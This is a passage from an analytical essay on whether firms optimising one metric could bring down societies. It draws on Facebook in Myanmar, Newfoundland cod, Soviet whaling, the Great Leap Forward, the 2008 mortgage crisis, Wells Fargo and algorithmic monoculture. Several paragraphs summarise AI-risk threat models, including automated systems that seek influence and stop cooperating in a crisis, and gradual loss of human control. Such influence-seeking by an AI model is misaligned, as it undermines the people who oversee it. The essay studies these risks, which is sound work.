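The most serious accusation against Facebook concerns Myanmar. Starting in August 2017, the army burned villages and killed thousands of Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 fled to Bangladesh. In 2018 a United Nations fact-finding mission called Facebook a useful instrument for people spreading hatred, in a country where for most users "Facebook is the Internet". It judged the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission's chair said social media had played a "determining role". Facebook later accepted it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Reuters reported that in early 2015 only two people reviewing posts for the company could speak Burmese.

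The persecution of the Rohingya is much older than the platform. The army drove some 200,000 Rohingya out of the country in 1978. A 1982 law denied most Rohingya citizenship, and the army drove out about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. In 2012, when hardly anyone in Myanmar had internet access, violence in Rakhine State displaced about 140,000 people, most of them Rohingya. Soldiers carried out the 2017 operation under orders, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts.

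The UN mission did not measure how much Facebook contributed to the violence in Myanmar, and asked for an independent examination of how far posts had led to it. The effect of Facebook's ranking algorithms is even harder to estimate, because the pages that army officers ran under false names could also have spread hatred through a purely chronological feed if the platform had too few moderators. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that the algorithms had actively amplified the hatred. That is likely, given how they worked elsewhere, but the evidence is mostly about Facebook in general rather than what people in Rakhine saw.

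The Rohingya of northern Rakhine lost nearly all their food, protection and government. But a functioning army inflicted this deliberately, so it was not a case of a society failing because optimising a metric had depleted what the society depended on. Myanmar also brought Facebook so little revenue that losing every user there would not have noticeably hurt the company's results, which made the harm an externality.

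### Did the platforms wear out their own inputs?

Premise 3 is true only if the harm a platform causes also lowers its own score. Meta's accounts show little sign of that. Its revenue rose from $40.7 billion in 2017 to about $201 billion in 2025, and by the end of 2025 some 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day.

Trust in social media is in a worse state. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, 64% of American adults said social media had a mostly negative effect on the country. Thomas and Uminsky expected short-term metrics to damage users' trust in the long run, and cited reports that scandals were making it harder for Facebook to recruit engineers. Meta kept growing despite both problems. It might have grown even faster with a better reputation, but the collapse argument depends on an observable decline.

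People can dislike a platform and still find it hard to leave while others stay. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn and colleagues (2023) asked American university students how much money they would need to give up TikTok for a month. If everyone else stayed, they wanted $59 on average, but they would have paid $28 for all the students at their university, themselves included, to give it up. For Instagram the amounts were $47 and $10. The students were staying partly because the others did, like the 20 hospitals, which explains how usage can keep rising while users grow unhappier.

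Facebook began as a place to see what friends had posted, and those posts were one input to the feed that did decline. By 2025, Americans spent only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts, down from 22% and 11% two years earlier, according to figures Meta presented at its antitrust trial. Meta replaced the missing posts with videos from strangers, chosen by better recommendation systems, and total use went up. Teenagers also left Facebook in large numbers, but many of them went to Instagram, which Meta owned. Pew found that 71% of Americans aged 13 to 17 used Facebook in 2014 and 2015, compared with about a third by 2022.

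Unlike a fishery on a lake with no second species to catch, Meta could switch from friends' content to strangers' content and from one app to another, so it never had to stop because an input had run out. This weakens premise 3 for the best-documented case of a metric pursued at enormous scale. It also means that self-correction can't be said to have restrained the platforms, because falling results rarely forced them to change.

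Sometimes tracking the same metric for longer reversed the result. In 2022, Facebook's analysts described an experiment in which the company sent people far fewer notifications. Visits fell at first, but over about a year they recovered and then rose above their original level. A team judged on quarterly figures would have ended the experiment before visits recovered.

### What restrained the platforms

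Companies changed some metrics themselves, usually after bad publicity. In January 2019, YouTube began to reduce how often it recommended videos that came close to breaking its rules. It said that by the end of that year, the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they did not subscribe to had fallen by 70%.

Advertisers had less influence than their share of the revenue suggests. In July 2020 more than 1,000 of them stopped buying advertisements on Facebook in protest at hateful content. Facebook's revenue for July to September was still 22% higher than a year earlier, because millions of small businesses kept buying. X depended more on large brands, and in July 2023 its owner, Elon Musk, said that its advertising revenue had fallen by about half. The brands had left mainly over his changes to moderation and his own posts, rather than over engagement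 ranking.

American courts were slow to act because federal law protects platforms from most claims over what their users post. Lawyers for young users and their families therefore argued that the products themselves were defective, pointing to endless scrolling, videos that play automatically and constant notifications. They also had Meta's own research, including a slide Haugen disclosed in which 32% of teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies said Instagram made them feel worse.

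In March 2026, a jury in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case brought by a young woman who had used their products since childhood, and awarded her $6 million. The same week, a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading the state's residents about the safety of its platforms. Both companies said they would appeal. The Los Angeles verdict concerned one woman, so it is weak evidence about the average user, for whom the experiments found small effects.

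The New Mexico penalty equals about 16 hours of Meta's 2025 revenue. The Los Angeles case may matter more, because thousands of similar claims were pending. If 2,000 of them resulted in the same award, the total would be $12 billion, or about 6% of Meta's annual revenue. The harm would then start to affect Meta's finances, years after its own researchers first described it.

Legislators have begun to regulate the feeds. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their recommendations create and to offer at least one feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. In February 2026, the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's addictive design broke the act. Since December 2025, Australia has required platforms to keep out users under 16.

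The experiments suggest which rules companies would resist most. A chronological feed sharply reduced the time people spent on Facebook and Instagram but had no measurable effect on their politics. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly less hostile and barely reduced their use of the platforms, but a regulator or the company would have to decide which political posts count as hostile.

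## What happened when earlier institutions pursued a single target?

Engagement-driven feeds are still in use, and courts and regulators have only begun to act on them, so nobody knows how that case will end. Older institutions also pursued a single target for years, without AI, and some of those cases are over. For five of them, historians, official inquiries and scientists have worked out what pursuing the target depleted, who foresaw it and whether anything recovered.

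### The Newfoundland cod fishery

Northern cod, the stock off Newfoundland and Labrador, once supported one of the world's largest fisheries. Foreign factory trawlers helped push the catch to a peak of 810,000 tonnes in 1968. In 1977, Canada took control of the waters out to 200 miles. The Canadian government ran the fishery largely to create jobs. *Unnatural Disaster* (Brubaker, 2000) cites a 1970 policy that made employment the main objective, and a 1976 policy that based catches on economic and social needs rather than on what the stock could yield. A witness later told a Canadian House of Commons committee that the people who advised on quotas in the 1980s spent very little time discussing the state of the stock.

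By 1986, scientists' two ways of estimating how many cod were left gave conflicting results. Research surveys showed a decline since 1983, while the catch rates of commercial trawlers had risen. A trawler with sonar can find the remaining fish, so it can keep filling its nets as the stock shrinks. George Winters, a scientist in the fisheries department, wrote that year that his colleagues had overestimated the stock since 1977 because they relied on the trawlers' figures. University biologists working for inshore fishers, whose own catches were falling, also concluded there were fewer cod than the department thought.

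Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich report in *Is scientific inquiry incompatible with government information control?* that the department's scientific committee conceded fishing had been killing cod at about twice the intended rate, but that the department dismissed the biologists' review as superficial. That autumn's survey showed more growth than was possible in a single year. Scientists included the survey in the next assessment anyway, and the concern faded.

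By 1989 the official advice had changed. According to Oceans North's *Will northern cod's past also be its future* (2019), scientists recommended a quota of 125,000 tonnes for both 1989 and 1990, but the government set 235,000 and then 197,000. A Fisheries and Oceans Canada document from about that time explains that rebuilding might have to take longer in order to reduce the economic effects of cuts. The scientists share some of the blame, because their committee listed 100,000 tonnes as an option for 1991 but advised that there was no need to go that low. The minister chose 190,000. In July 1992, with the spawning stock at roughly a hundredth of its former size, the government closed the fishery.

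The closure of cod and related fisheries put about 40,000 people out of work across Atlantic Canada. Newfoundland and Labrador lost about a tenth of its population between 1991 and 2001, but the federal government paid income support, and fishing crews switched to other species. The Independent's *Cod and the Fishery* notes that the total value of the province's catch rose.

The government expected the closure to last two years, but the commercial fishery reopened after 32. It had projected that the spawning stock would grow by 126% to 200% a year, when published research suggested 9% to 19%. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) puts the spawning stock at 542,000 tonnes, up from 338,000 two years earlier, and gives it a 70% chance of being in the "Healthy Zone". The assessment also notes that revised benchmarks have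 made the stock's status look better than the extra fish alone would justify. Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn’t Mean Recovery* (2026) attributes the "Healthy Zone" label largely to those revisions. In June the government raised the quota to 59,000 tonnes, about 7% of the 1968 catch.

Scientists still disagree about how much of the collapse fishing caused. In the department's model, deaths from natural causes peaked between 1992 and 1994 at a rate that would kill about 92% of adult cod in a year. According to The Narwhal, fisheries scientists George Rose and Carl Walters argued in 2019 that the department had overestimated natural deaths and underestimated overfishing. Even by the department's account, years of high quotas had left the stock little able to withstand a period of poor conditions.

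Brubaker, who favours private fishing rights, argues that permanent owners would almost certainly have protected the cod. The resource model only partly supports her claim. At the published growth rates, an owner who could earn 8% elsewhere and paid nothing to catch fish would have kept about 6% to 26% of a full stock.

### Soviet whaling

From 1948 the Soviet Union secretly ignored the international whaling rules it had signed. Ivashchenko and Clapham, in *Too Much Is Never Enough*, estimate that its fleets killed 534,119 whales and did not report 178,726 of them. Inverse puts the totals at about 550,000 killed since the Second World War and 360,000 reported.

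State planners set each fleet an output target without regard to how many whales there were. Crews that met it earned bonuses of 25% to 60% of their salary. Planners often set the next year's target at whatever the fleet had just achieved, so a good season made the next target harder to meet. In 1966, 73% of the whales that one fleet killed in the North Pacific were illegal catches, mostly because too few legal ones were left, and the fleet still missed its target.

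People on the ships saw what was happening. Fleet scientists wrote in a secret 1962 report that three populations of humpbacks were "almost completely wiped out". In 1968 the inspectors on one fleet received two telegrams at the same time, one calling further illegal whaling unacceptable and the other proposing an extra 12,000 tons of output. The inspectors threatened the captains with penalties, and the fleet caught nothing for three days. The ministry then told the inspectors to help meet the plan.

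The false reports also misled the International Whaling Commission. Soviet fleets were killing many undersized female sperm whales in the North Pacific but reporting them as males. The Commission therefore concluded that hunters were taking too many males, and it lowered the minimum legal length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to encourage the killing of females, which were already badly depleted.

Norway proposed international observers in 1954. The Soviet Union, often with Japan's help, delayed them until 1972, and even then its crews hid whales from the observers. In the observers' first year, the crews killed at least 17 protected blue whales, according to Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought*. The last fleet stopped in 1987, after most of the others had run out of whales or worn out their ships.

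The damage to people was small, mainly the closure of whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand. The whales have recovered unevenly. Australia removed humpbacks from its list of threatened species in 2022, but Ivashchenko and Clapham cite an estimate of only 30 right whales in the eastern North Pacific.

State planning explains only part of this. Whalers from several countries, including private companies, had already depleted blue and humpback whales before the Second World War. For years, Dutch delegates blocked lower catch limits by arguing that the science was uncertain. Soviet fleets could keep whaling longer because they didn't have to make a profit.

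### Grain quotas in the Great Leap Forward

In 1958 Mao Zedong's government moved China's farmers into large communes. These were supposed to raise grain output enormously, while millions of people left the fields to make steel. Officials competed to report record harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for that year, nearly twice the real harvest of about 200 million.

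These reports became deadly because the state used them to calculate its share of the harvest. Suppose a commune grows 100 tonnes, needs 70 to eat and reports 200. If the state takes 30% of the reported harvest, it collects 60 tonnes and leaves 40. If the commune had reported 100 tonnes, the state would have collected 30 and left the 70 it needed.

China's actual grain harvest fell to about 170 million tonnes in 1959 and 144 million in 1960. The state's share, minus the grain it sold back to the countryside, rose from about 17% in 1957 to 28% in 1959. That year China also exported over 4 million tonnes, roughly enough to feed 20 million people.

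Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, criticised the policy in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and began a campaign against "rightists" that punished officials for similar doubts. Procurement went up. Household registration tied villagers to their communes. In some of the worst areas, militias guarded the roads to keep starving people in, and officials intercepted letters asking for help.

Estimates of the number who died in China's Great Famine run from about 16.5 to 45 million. Xin Meng, Nancy Qian and Pierre Yared (2015) found that the countryside on average still had enough food to prevent a severe famine. In normal years the regions that grew more grain per person had fewer deaths, but during the famine they had more. They attribute this to a procurement system that took a larger share from productive regions and couldn't adjust when their harvests fell. Bad weather, which the Chinese government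 long blamed for the famine, did reduce some harvests, but it doesn't explain why people starved in the places that grew the most food.

From late 1960 the leadership cut procurement, allowed private plots again and began to import grain. Output returned to its 1957 level by the middle of the decade. Throughout the famine the Communist Party kept control of the army, the police and the grain stores, and used them to collect the quotas. Even this case, by far the worst of the five, was not a societal collapse in the strict sense, because the state could still govern although it failed to feed its people for about three years.

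### Mortgages and credit ratings before 2008

American lenders in the early 2000s earned a fee on each mortgage they made and then sold most of the loans to investors, so they gained from volume and passed on much of the risk. Banks combined the loans into securities and paid agencies to rate them. An agency that was too strict could lose the business to a competitor, so the agencies also pursued volume.

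The ratings depended on an assumption about how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose a security loses money only if two loans both default, and each has a 10% chance of defaulting. If the defaults are independent, the risk of a loss is 1%. If the loans would default only together, because of a shared cause such as a national fall in house prices, the risk is 10%. The agencies' models gave very little weight to such a fall.

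According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, Moody's gave its highest rating to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007. It later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated that highly in 2006.

Lenders lowered their own standards and so undermined investors' trust in the ratings. Benjamin Keys and colleagues (2010) tried to measure how selling loans on affected lenders' screening of borrowers. Loans to people with credit scores just above 620 were easier to sell than loans to people just below it. If lenders had screened both groups equally, those just above 620 should have defaulted slightly less, but their loans defaulted 10% to 25% more often. Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman (2014) disputed this explanation, arguing that lenders used 620 as a cutoff for how carefully to check borrowers, whether or not they planned to sell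 the loans.

There were many warnings, most of them public. From 2000, about 11,000 property appraisers signed a petition complaining that lenders pressed them to inflate house values. In 2004, the FBI warned of an epidemic of mortgage fraud. But any lender that tightened its standards would have lost business to others, and regulators with the power to intervene didn't use it. The commission's majority concluded that the crisis was avoidable, though its dissenting members put more weight on foreign capital flows and government housing policy.

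This was the only one of the five cases in which private firms caused worldwide damage by pursuing their targets. American households lost about $11 trillion in wealth, some four million families had lost their homes by early 2011, and the world economy shrank slightly in 2009. One study estimated at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America, based on how far rates rose above their earlier trend. Governments and central banks spent or lent enormous sums to stop the losses from spreading. American employment returned to its earlier peak in 2014.

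### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, wanted each household to hold eight of its products, because customers with more accounts tended to be more profitable and stay longer. Branch staff had daily sales quotas, and managers threatened to dismiss people who missed them. Many employees met their quotas by opening accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The bank later counted up to 3.5 million potentially unauthorised accounts between 2009 and 2016, though reviewers couldn't tell how many were fraudulent. These accounts raised the number of products per household, which was supposed to indicate loyalty, without making customers more loyal.

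According to a 2017 report by the bank's independent directors, internal investigators counted 63 cases of staff manipulating their sales in 2000 and expected 680 four years later. In 2004 they recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the sales goals. Senior managers kept the goals, treated the cases as individual misconduct and dismissed some 5,300 employees over five years. The Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure in 2013, and regulators and the city of Los Angeles fined the bank $185 million in September 2016.

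Customers responded within weeks, opening 44% fewer current accounts at Wells Fargo in October 2016 than a year earlier. The bank had abolished the sales goals by then, and its chief executive resigned that month. It still made a profit of $21.9 billion in 2016. In 2018 the Federal Reserve capped the bank at its existing size until June 2025. The scandal harmed customers, employees who lost their jobs or whose careers suffered, and the bank's reputation, but the harm did not spread to the banking system.

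### Did it matter whether a firm or a state set the target?

These cases suggest the hypothesis that firms pursuing a single target ruin a resource, a region or a market, while mass death follows when a state sets the target, punishes people for reporting bad news and stops people from leaving.

| Case | Target | What it used up | Early warnings | Why it continued | Reach | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
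| Cod | Jobs, through high quotas | The spawning stock | Fishers and scientists, 1986 | Cuts would cost jobs | One region | Partial, after three decades |
| Whaling | Output per season | Several whale populations | Fleet scientists, by 1962 | The ministry overruled inspectors | Whales and foreign whalers | Uneven |
| Great Leap Forward | Grain deliveries | Villagers' food | Peng Dehuai, 1959 | Purges, false reports, blocked roads | A whole country | Harvests by the mid-1960s |
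| Mortgages | Volume of loans and ratings | Lending standards, trust | Appraisers, from 2000 | Fees and competition | The world economy | Several years |
| Wells Fargo | Products per household | Customers' trust | Internal investigators, by 2004 | Managers blamed individuals | One bank | Within a decade |

The Great Leap Forward fits the hypothesis, and so does an earlier famine that is not among the five cases. In 1932 and 1933 Soviet officials seized grain to meet quotas, and in January 1933 they barred peasants in Ukraine and the Kuban region from leaving to look for food. The famine killed about five to nine million people across the Soviet Union.

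But a state's target isn't enough to cause mass death. Canada's government set the cod quotas and discouraged its scientists from speaking freely, but fishers could commission their own study, vote and move to another province. Soviet whaling met all three conditions and still caused no mass death, because nobody depended on whales to survive.

A company can do this too. The East India Company, a British trading firm with its own army, gained the right to collect Bengal's taxes in 1765. Drought ruined the harvests of 1768 and 1769, and famine followed in 1770. The traditional estimate is that ten million people died, about a third of the population, while the historian Rajat Datta puts the figure nearer 1.2 million. Warren Hastings, the Company's governor, reported in 1772 that net taxes were higher in 1771 than in 1768. One reason was a levy that made surviving villagers pay the taxes of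 neighbours who had died or fled.

The Company was governing Bengal by then, but its shareholders still expected dividends and could dismiss its directors. A defender of the hypothesis could therefore count it as a state only by conceding the main point. In the Congo Free State, which King Leopold II of Belgium owned personally from 1885 to 1908, private companies enforced rubber quotas by taking hostages and killing people. Estimates of the population loss range from about one million to more than ten million because nobody had taken a reliable census.

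Tobacco is a harder counterexample, because cigarette companies had no soldiers. They pursued sales, and the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century. Still, two of the hypothesis's conditions held in a weaker form. The companies hid or disputed evidence of the harm for decades, and addiction made it hard for customers to quit. The deaths were also spread over several generations, and the affected societies kept functioning and mostly grew richer.

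These cases are consistent with a narrower version of the hypothesis. Targets caused mass death when meeting them took food or health from people who couldn't easily refuse, and when news of the harm didn't reach, or didn't persuade, anyone able to stop it. States have met these conditions more often than firms because they control police, borders and newspapers. The economist Amartya Sen observed that major famines don't happen in functioning democracies with a free press, which also fits this version.

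Most firms that deploy AI have much less power over people than the East India Company did. A retailer's scheduling software can't stop a cashier from resigning, although she may have trouble finding a better job. The risk is higher where people have no alternative, as with a system that approves welfare payments or a dominant insurer's software for deciding which treatments to cover.

### How far the comparison can go

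Writers have often used Easter Island as a warning about what humanity might do to the planet, and the analogy has persisted even though the evidence no longer supports it. In the version that Jared Diamond popularised in *Collapse* (2005), the islanders cut down their forests, partly to move their giant statues. Soil erosion, hunger and war followed, and the population crashed before Europeans arrived in 1722.

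In 2024 Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues published the genomes of 15 islanders who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. They found no sign of the sharp loss of genetic diversity that a crash in the 1600s would have caused. The genomes fitted a population that grew steadily until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders took away about 1,500 people and smallpox killed many of those who remained. By 1877 only about 110 islanders were left. Fifteen genomes are a small sample, but another 2024 study also provides evidence against an earlier crash. It estimated that the island's rock gardens could have fed only about 3,000 people, so there was probably never a much larger population to collapse.

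The Easter Islanders destroyed their trees, and rats contributed by eating the palm nuts. Their society survived the loss, and the catastrophe that came later had outside causes.

The five cases have a different problem, selection bias, because people write inquiries and histories about disasters. If 1,000 institutions pushed a target too far and 950 of them noticed and turned back, a search for case studies would mostly find the other 50. The cases can show how pursuing a target can destroy what it depends on, but not how often this happens.

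Fisheries are one of the few fields in which someone has counted successes as well as failures. Ray Hilborn and colleagues reported in 2020 that scientifically assessed fish stocks, which supply about half the world's catch, were on average increasing and close to their target levels. This sample is also biased, because countries that assess their stocks tend to manage them better. But the finding suggests that Newfoundland's cod fishery was not typical of regulated fisheries.

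### What is different about AI

A firm can change an AI system in days, whereas six years passed between Winters's warning and the cod moratorium. This *speed* helps when harms appear quickly, as they did with trading and house-buying software. But it makes slow harms worse, because an assistant could spread to every hospital before any loss of skill among junior doctors showed up.

Copying one system across many firms removes the variety that limited some earlier disasters. Some of China's provincial leaders enforced the Great Leap Forward more zealously than others. By the historian Cao Shuji's estimates, about 18% of the population died in Anhui and about 1% in neighbouring Jiangxi. A single program setting the quotas in both provinces would probably have brought their death rates closer together, which would have removed evidence that the famine was avoidable. The rating agencies were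 closer to having a single system, since their models shared a flaw in how they treated house prices. However, a developer that finds a fault in a copied system can correct every copy at once.

*Better measurement* mostly improves safety, though these cases suggest it would help less than one might hope. In China, satellite images would have exposed the invented harvests, and might have helped if officials had dared to report what the images showed. But the Soviet ministry already had accurate secret reports, and Wells Fargo's investigators had counted the cases of cheating. Cheaper measurement also makes targets easier to set, because a chain that can time every task in its shops can set a quota for each one.

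Whaling inspectors, appraisers and bank clerks all complained about the targets they worked under, and some told outsiders. A firm that automates such jobs loses people who might object, and measurement alone doesn't replace them. Its systems would also have to report harm to someone outside the chain of command.

Software is easier to shut down than a fishing fleet, at least at first. Canada kept its fishing quotas high because cutting them would have put whole towns out of work. A hospital that switches off its rostering software in the first month loses little, because the managers who used to draw up the rosters are still there. After five years those managers may have left, and the hospital would then have much the same reason to delay a shutdown as the Canadian government had to delay cutting quotas.

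## Could damage done by separate firms bring down a whole society?

A hospital that can no longer do without its rostering software is in trouble, but the town around it still has food, police and probably another hospital. A whole society is in danger only if the damage spreads from one firm to others, or if something does the same damage to all of them at once. Premise 5 requires one of these, as well as lasting damage.

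Writers on AI risk have described three ways that damage done by separate firms could bring down a society. Firms that rely on the same model might all fail together. One firm's failure might spread through the banks, power lines and suppliers it shares with others. Or many smaller harms might slowly leave a society too weak to recover from a shock it would once have survived.

### Many firms using one model

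*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many firms make decisions with the same algorithm or very similar ones. It resembles planting a whole region with one variety of a crop, where a disease that can kill one plant can kill nearly all of them.

Suppose ten companies deliver a region's food, and each company's ordering software fails on one day in 100. The shops can cope unless four or more companies fail on the same day. If the ten use separate systems that fail independently, that happens about once in 1,400 years. If they all use one system, they all fail together three or four times a year. Each company has the same number of bad days in both cases, so none of them could tell from its own records that the risk to the region had changed.

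On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update within 80 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, which took days. Microsoft estimated that less than 1% of all Windows computers had crashed. The case is evidence only about how far one supplier's mistake can reach, because the update wasn't AI and wasn't optimising a metric.

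A shared algorithm can also do harm when it works as intended. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that firms can make worse decisions overall when they share an algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the people it replaces. A small example with made-up numbers shows how.

Two firms each want to hire one of three applicants, who are worth 10, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. A coin toss decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can use either its own manager, who ranks the applicants correctly 70% of the time and in reverse order otherwise, or a shared algorithm, which is right 85% of the time and also reverses the order when wrong.

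If both firms use their managers, the best applicant misses out only when both managers are wrong, which happens 9% of the time. If both use the algorithm, she misses out whenever the algorithm is wrong, which is 15% of the time. The two hires are worth 9.68 in total when both firms use managers and 9.50 when both use the algorithm. But each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. A firm that switches alone raises its own average from 4.84 to 5.85, and its rival then gains by switching too.

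The loss in this example is about 2%, far short of ruin. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the loss in a hiring market where firms take advice, and concludes that monoculture in that market "seems to not pose a grave risk to the overall welfare". It does not settle whether the same is true in other models of monoculture.

A loss that is small on average can still be very large for some people, because every employer may reject an applicant whom a shared algorithm misjudges. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy of risks to whole societies, includes a story in which employers use a public algorithm to screen out applicants who are likely to be arrested. Innocent people who resemble past offenders can't find work, and some of them steal to get by. The police use the same algorithm, so they investigate the unemployed more often, and the new arrests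 confirm its predictions. None of this needs advanced AI. It could ruin the lives of a large minority, but the story includes no account of how the rest of society would fail.

### Failures that spread

A *cascade* is a failure that causes further failures. Suppose each firm that stops working stops R other firms on average. If R is below 1, a single failure stops an average of 1/(1 − R) firms, including the first. That is two firms if R is 0.5 and ten if R is 0.9. If R is above 1, the cascade can keep growing until there are no more firms left to stop.

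Optimising one metric can raise R by cutting the stock and spare capacity that absorb shocks, because these cost money. When a supplier shuts down for ten days, a factory with 15 days' worth of parts keeps working, but one with three days' worth stops, and its customers may stop too. Software that minimises cost per unit will run the stock down unless its score includes the risk of running out. Even then, the score would normally count the factory's own lost sales but not its customers' losses. This is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result applied to safety margins, which end at their minimum if the metric omits them.

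Connections between firms can also stop a cascade. In a 2015 paper on banks, Acemoglu and two colleagues found that dense financial links protect the system against small losses but endanger it when losses are large. Suppose ten banks can each survive a loss of 12. If one bank loses 100 and the ten share the loss equally, each loses 10 and they all survive. If it loses 150, each loses 15 and they all fail, whereas without the links only the first bank would have failed.

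Actual cascades have been serious but short. In August 2003, a power company in Ohio failed to trim the trees near its lines, and a software fault silenced the alarms in its control room. Lines sagged into the branches and shut down, others overloaded, and about 50 million people in the United States and Canada lost power. One study estimated about 90 additional deaths in New York City. Most people had electricity again within two days. After the 2011 earthquake in Japan, shortages of parts stopped factories far from the damaged area. Vasco Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the disaster lowered Japan's economic growth over the following year by about half a percentage point.

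Critch and Russell treat the flash crash of 2010 as a case of many firms' algorithms doing harm together, with nobody in particular responsible. They point out that people reversed the damage afterwards and warn that this may not always be possible. Their warning is reasonable, but the damage in 2010 could be reversed because the crash had mostly changed prices. A blackout likewise leaves the power stations intact. A cascade is more likely to do permanent damage if it destroys equipment that takes years to replace, or if nobody remembers how to run things by hand.

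Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* adds that automated systems may fail more often once a cascade has begun, because conditions no longer resemble those in their training data. He thinks an unrecoverable cascade would probably start during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. He also expects that a society good at fixing small failures might never get a medium-sized one as a warning. But the systems he describes seek influence for themselves and stop cooperating once they could survive the breakdown, which a parts-ordering program would not do.

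### Damage that slows recovery

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes "decisive" AI risks, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, from "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and other harms gradually weaken a society until a shock it could once have absorbed makes it collapse permanently.

A simple calculation shows why the weakening might go unnoticed. Suppose a society collapses when its total unrepaired damage reaches 100 units, and a shock does 40 units of damage every ten years. If the society repairs 5 units a year, it recovers fully after eight years. If it repairs only 4, it recovers just in time for the next shock. If it repairs only 3, it has 10 units of damage left when the second shock arrives and 20 when the third arrives, and it collapses at the seventh, 60 years after the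 first. An inquiry might well blame that last shock, even though it was no larger than the others.

The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the rate of repair stays fixed. Governments usually spend more on repairs after a disaster, and a society that noticed the backlog in year 30 would have decades to clear it.

Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, breaks a similar argument into three claims: AI will cause several distinct harms, these will do much more damage together than the sum of their separate effects, and the combined damage will be large enough for a catastrophe. He assumes that no single actor dominates the world, that change stays slow enough for people to follow, and that no AI agent pursues its goal without limit. These assumptions fit a world of ordinary firms better than those in most work on AI catastrophe.

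Much of the harm on Bales's list has little to do with metrics, because cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons need someone who wants to do harm. Accidents and lost wages fit the collapse argument better. Bales notes that AI could make fewer mistakes than people and still do more damage if each mistake brought down a whole connected system.

He wants to show only that such a catastrophe is plausible enough to study, so he concentrates on how things could go wrong and mostly sets aside AI's benefits, such as better defences against cyberattacks. That is a sensible way to search for dangers, but it can't show how likely they are. *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Schön, Hoffmann and Becker, 2025) has a similar limitation. It argues that AI in industries such as farming and oil could erode local knowledge and make communities and ecosystems less resilient,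 but its evidence is a literature review and six interviews, which it uses as illustrations.

In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) help explain how people could lose control gradually without AI taking it from them. They define control as the ability to set achievable goals and reliably achieve them. Control depends on a loop of noticing what is happening, deciding what to do and acting on the decision. AI far below superintelligence can break this loop, for example by distorting the information that officials rely on. Chin and colleagues also point out that losing control of lower-level goals doesn't necessarily mean losing control of higher ones. For example, a city that can't get its bus timetable right may still be able to keep its water clean.

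Leaded petrol is a real case of slow, widespread damage to something firms need from people. Companies began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s as a cheap way to make engines run smoothly, despite warnings that it was poisonous. Children who breathed the fumes grew up with slightly lower intelligence. Michael McFarland and colleagues estimated in 2022 that lead had lowered Americans' IQs by an average of 2.6 points. The last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped in 2021. The harm lasted about a century and affected nearly everyone, but it didn't bring down the societies that suffered it.

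### How often has one cause been enough?

Scholars have long debated whether a single cause can explain a society's collapse. In *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988), the anthropologist Joseph Tainter reviewed explanations such as drought, invasion and exhausted soil, and found them incomplete. Societies regularly deal with droughts and invasions, so explaining a collapse also requires explaining why that society failed to deal with the one it faced.

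Tainter argues that societies solve problems by adding officials, soldiers, laws and public works, and that each addition eventually brings less benefit than the last. A farming society's first canal might water 100 fields and its tenth only five, although both cost the same to maintain. Taxes rise, people gain less in return, and the society has little left for emergencies. In his account of Rome, emperors met rising military costs by reducing the silver in their coins and later by raising taxes, until some farmers abandoned their land.

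AI could slow this process or speed it up. If it makes administration cheaper, a society can solve more problems before the returns run out. But Christiano describes people repeatedly fixing their metrics until the fixes become too complicated to understand, much like the process Tainter describes.

Luke Kemp, a researcher at Cambridge, puts more weight on inequality. In *Goliath's Curse* (2025), he surveys some 5,000 years of history and argues that elites who took too much from everyone else left their societies so fragile that war, disease or a change in climate could destroy them. He adds that ordinary people were sometimes healthier after a collapse, because they had escaped taxes and forced labour. He expects a modern collapse to be much worse, since few people can now grow their own food and several states have nuclear weapons.

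Neither book gives a reliable percentage of collapses that had a single cause, and the evidence from early societies is probably too poor to calculate one. Even cases that seem simple had several causes. The Spanish conquered the Inca Empire with only a few hundred soldiers of their own, but smallpox had probably reached the empire before they did, the Incas had just fought a civil war, and many Inca subjects joined the invaders.

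Historians who look for several causes of a collapse will usually find them, so the pattern of multiple causes may partly reflect how they work. Still, it would be unusual for one kind of mistake by firms to bring down an otherwise healthy society. More plausibly, such mistakes could weaken a society that then faced a war or an epidemic.

Tainter also thought a single state was unlikely to collapse in a world full of other states, because a neighbour would take it over or support it. Somalia is a partial exception. Its government fell in 1991 during a civil war, and the country had no effective national government for about two decades. Foreign aid helped feed many of its people, though a famine in 1992 killed more than 200,000.

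### What might stop the damage

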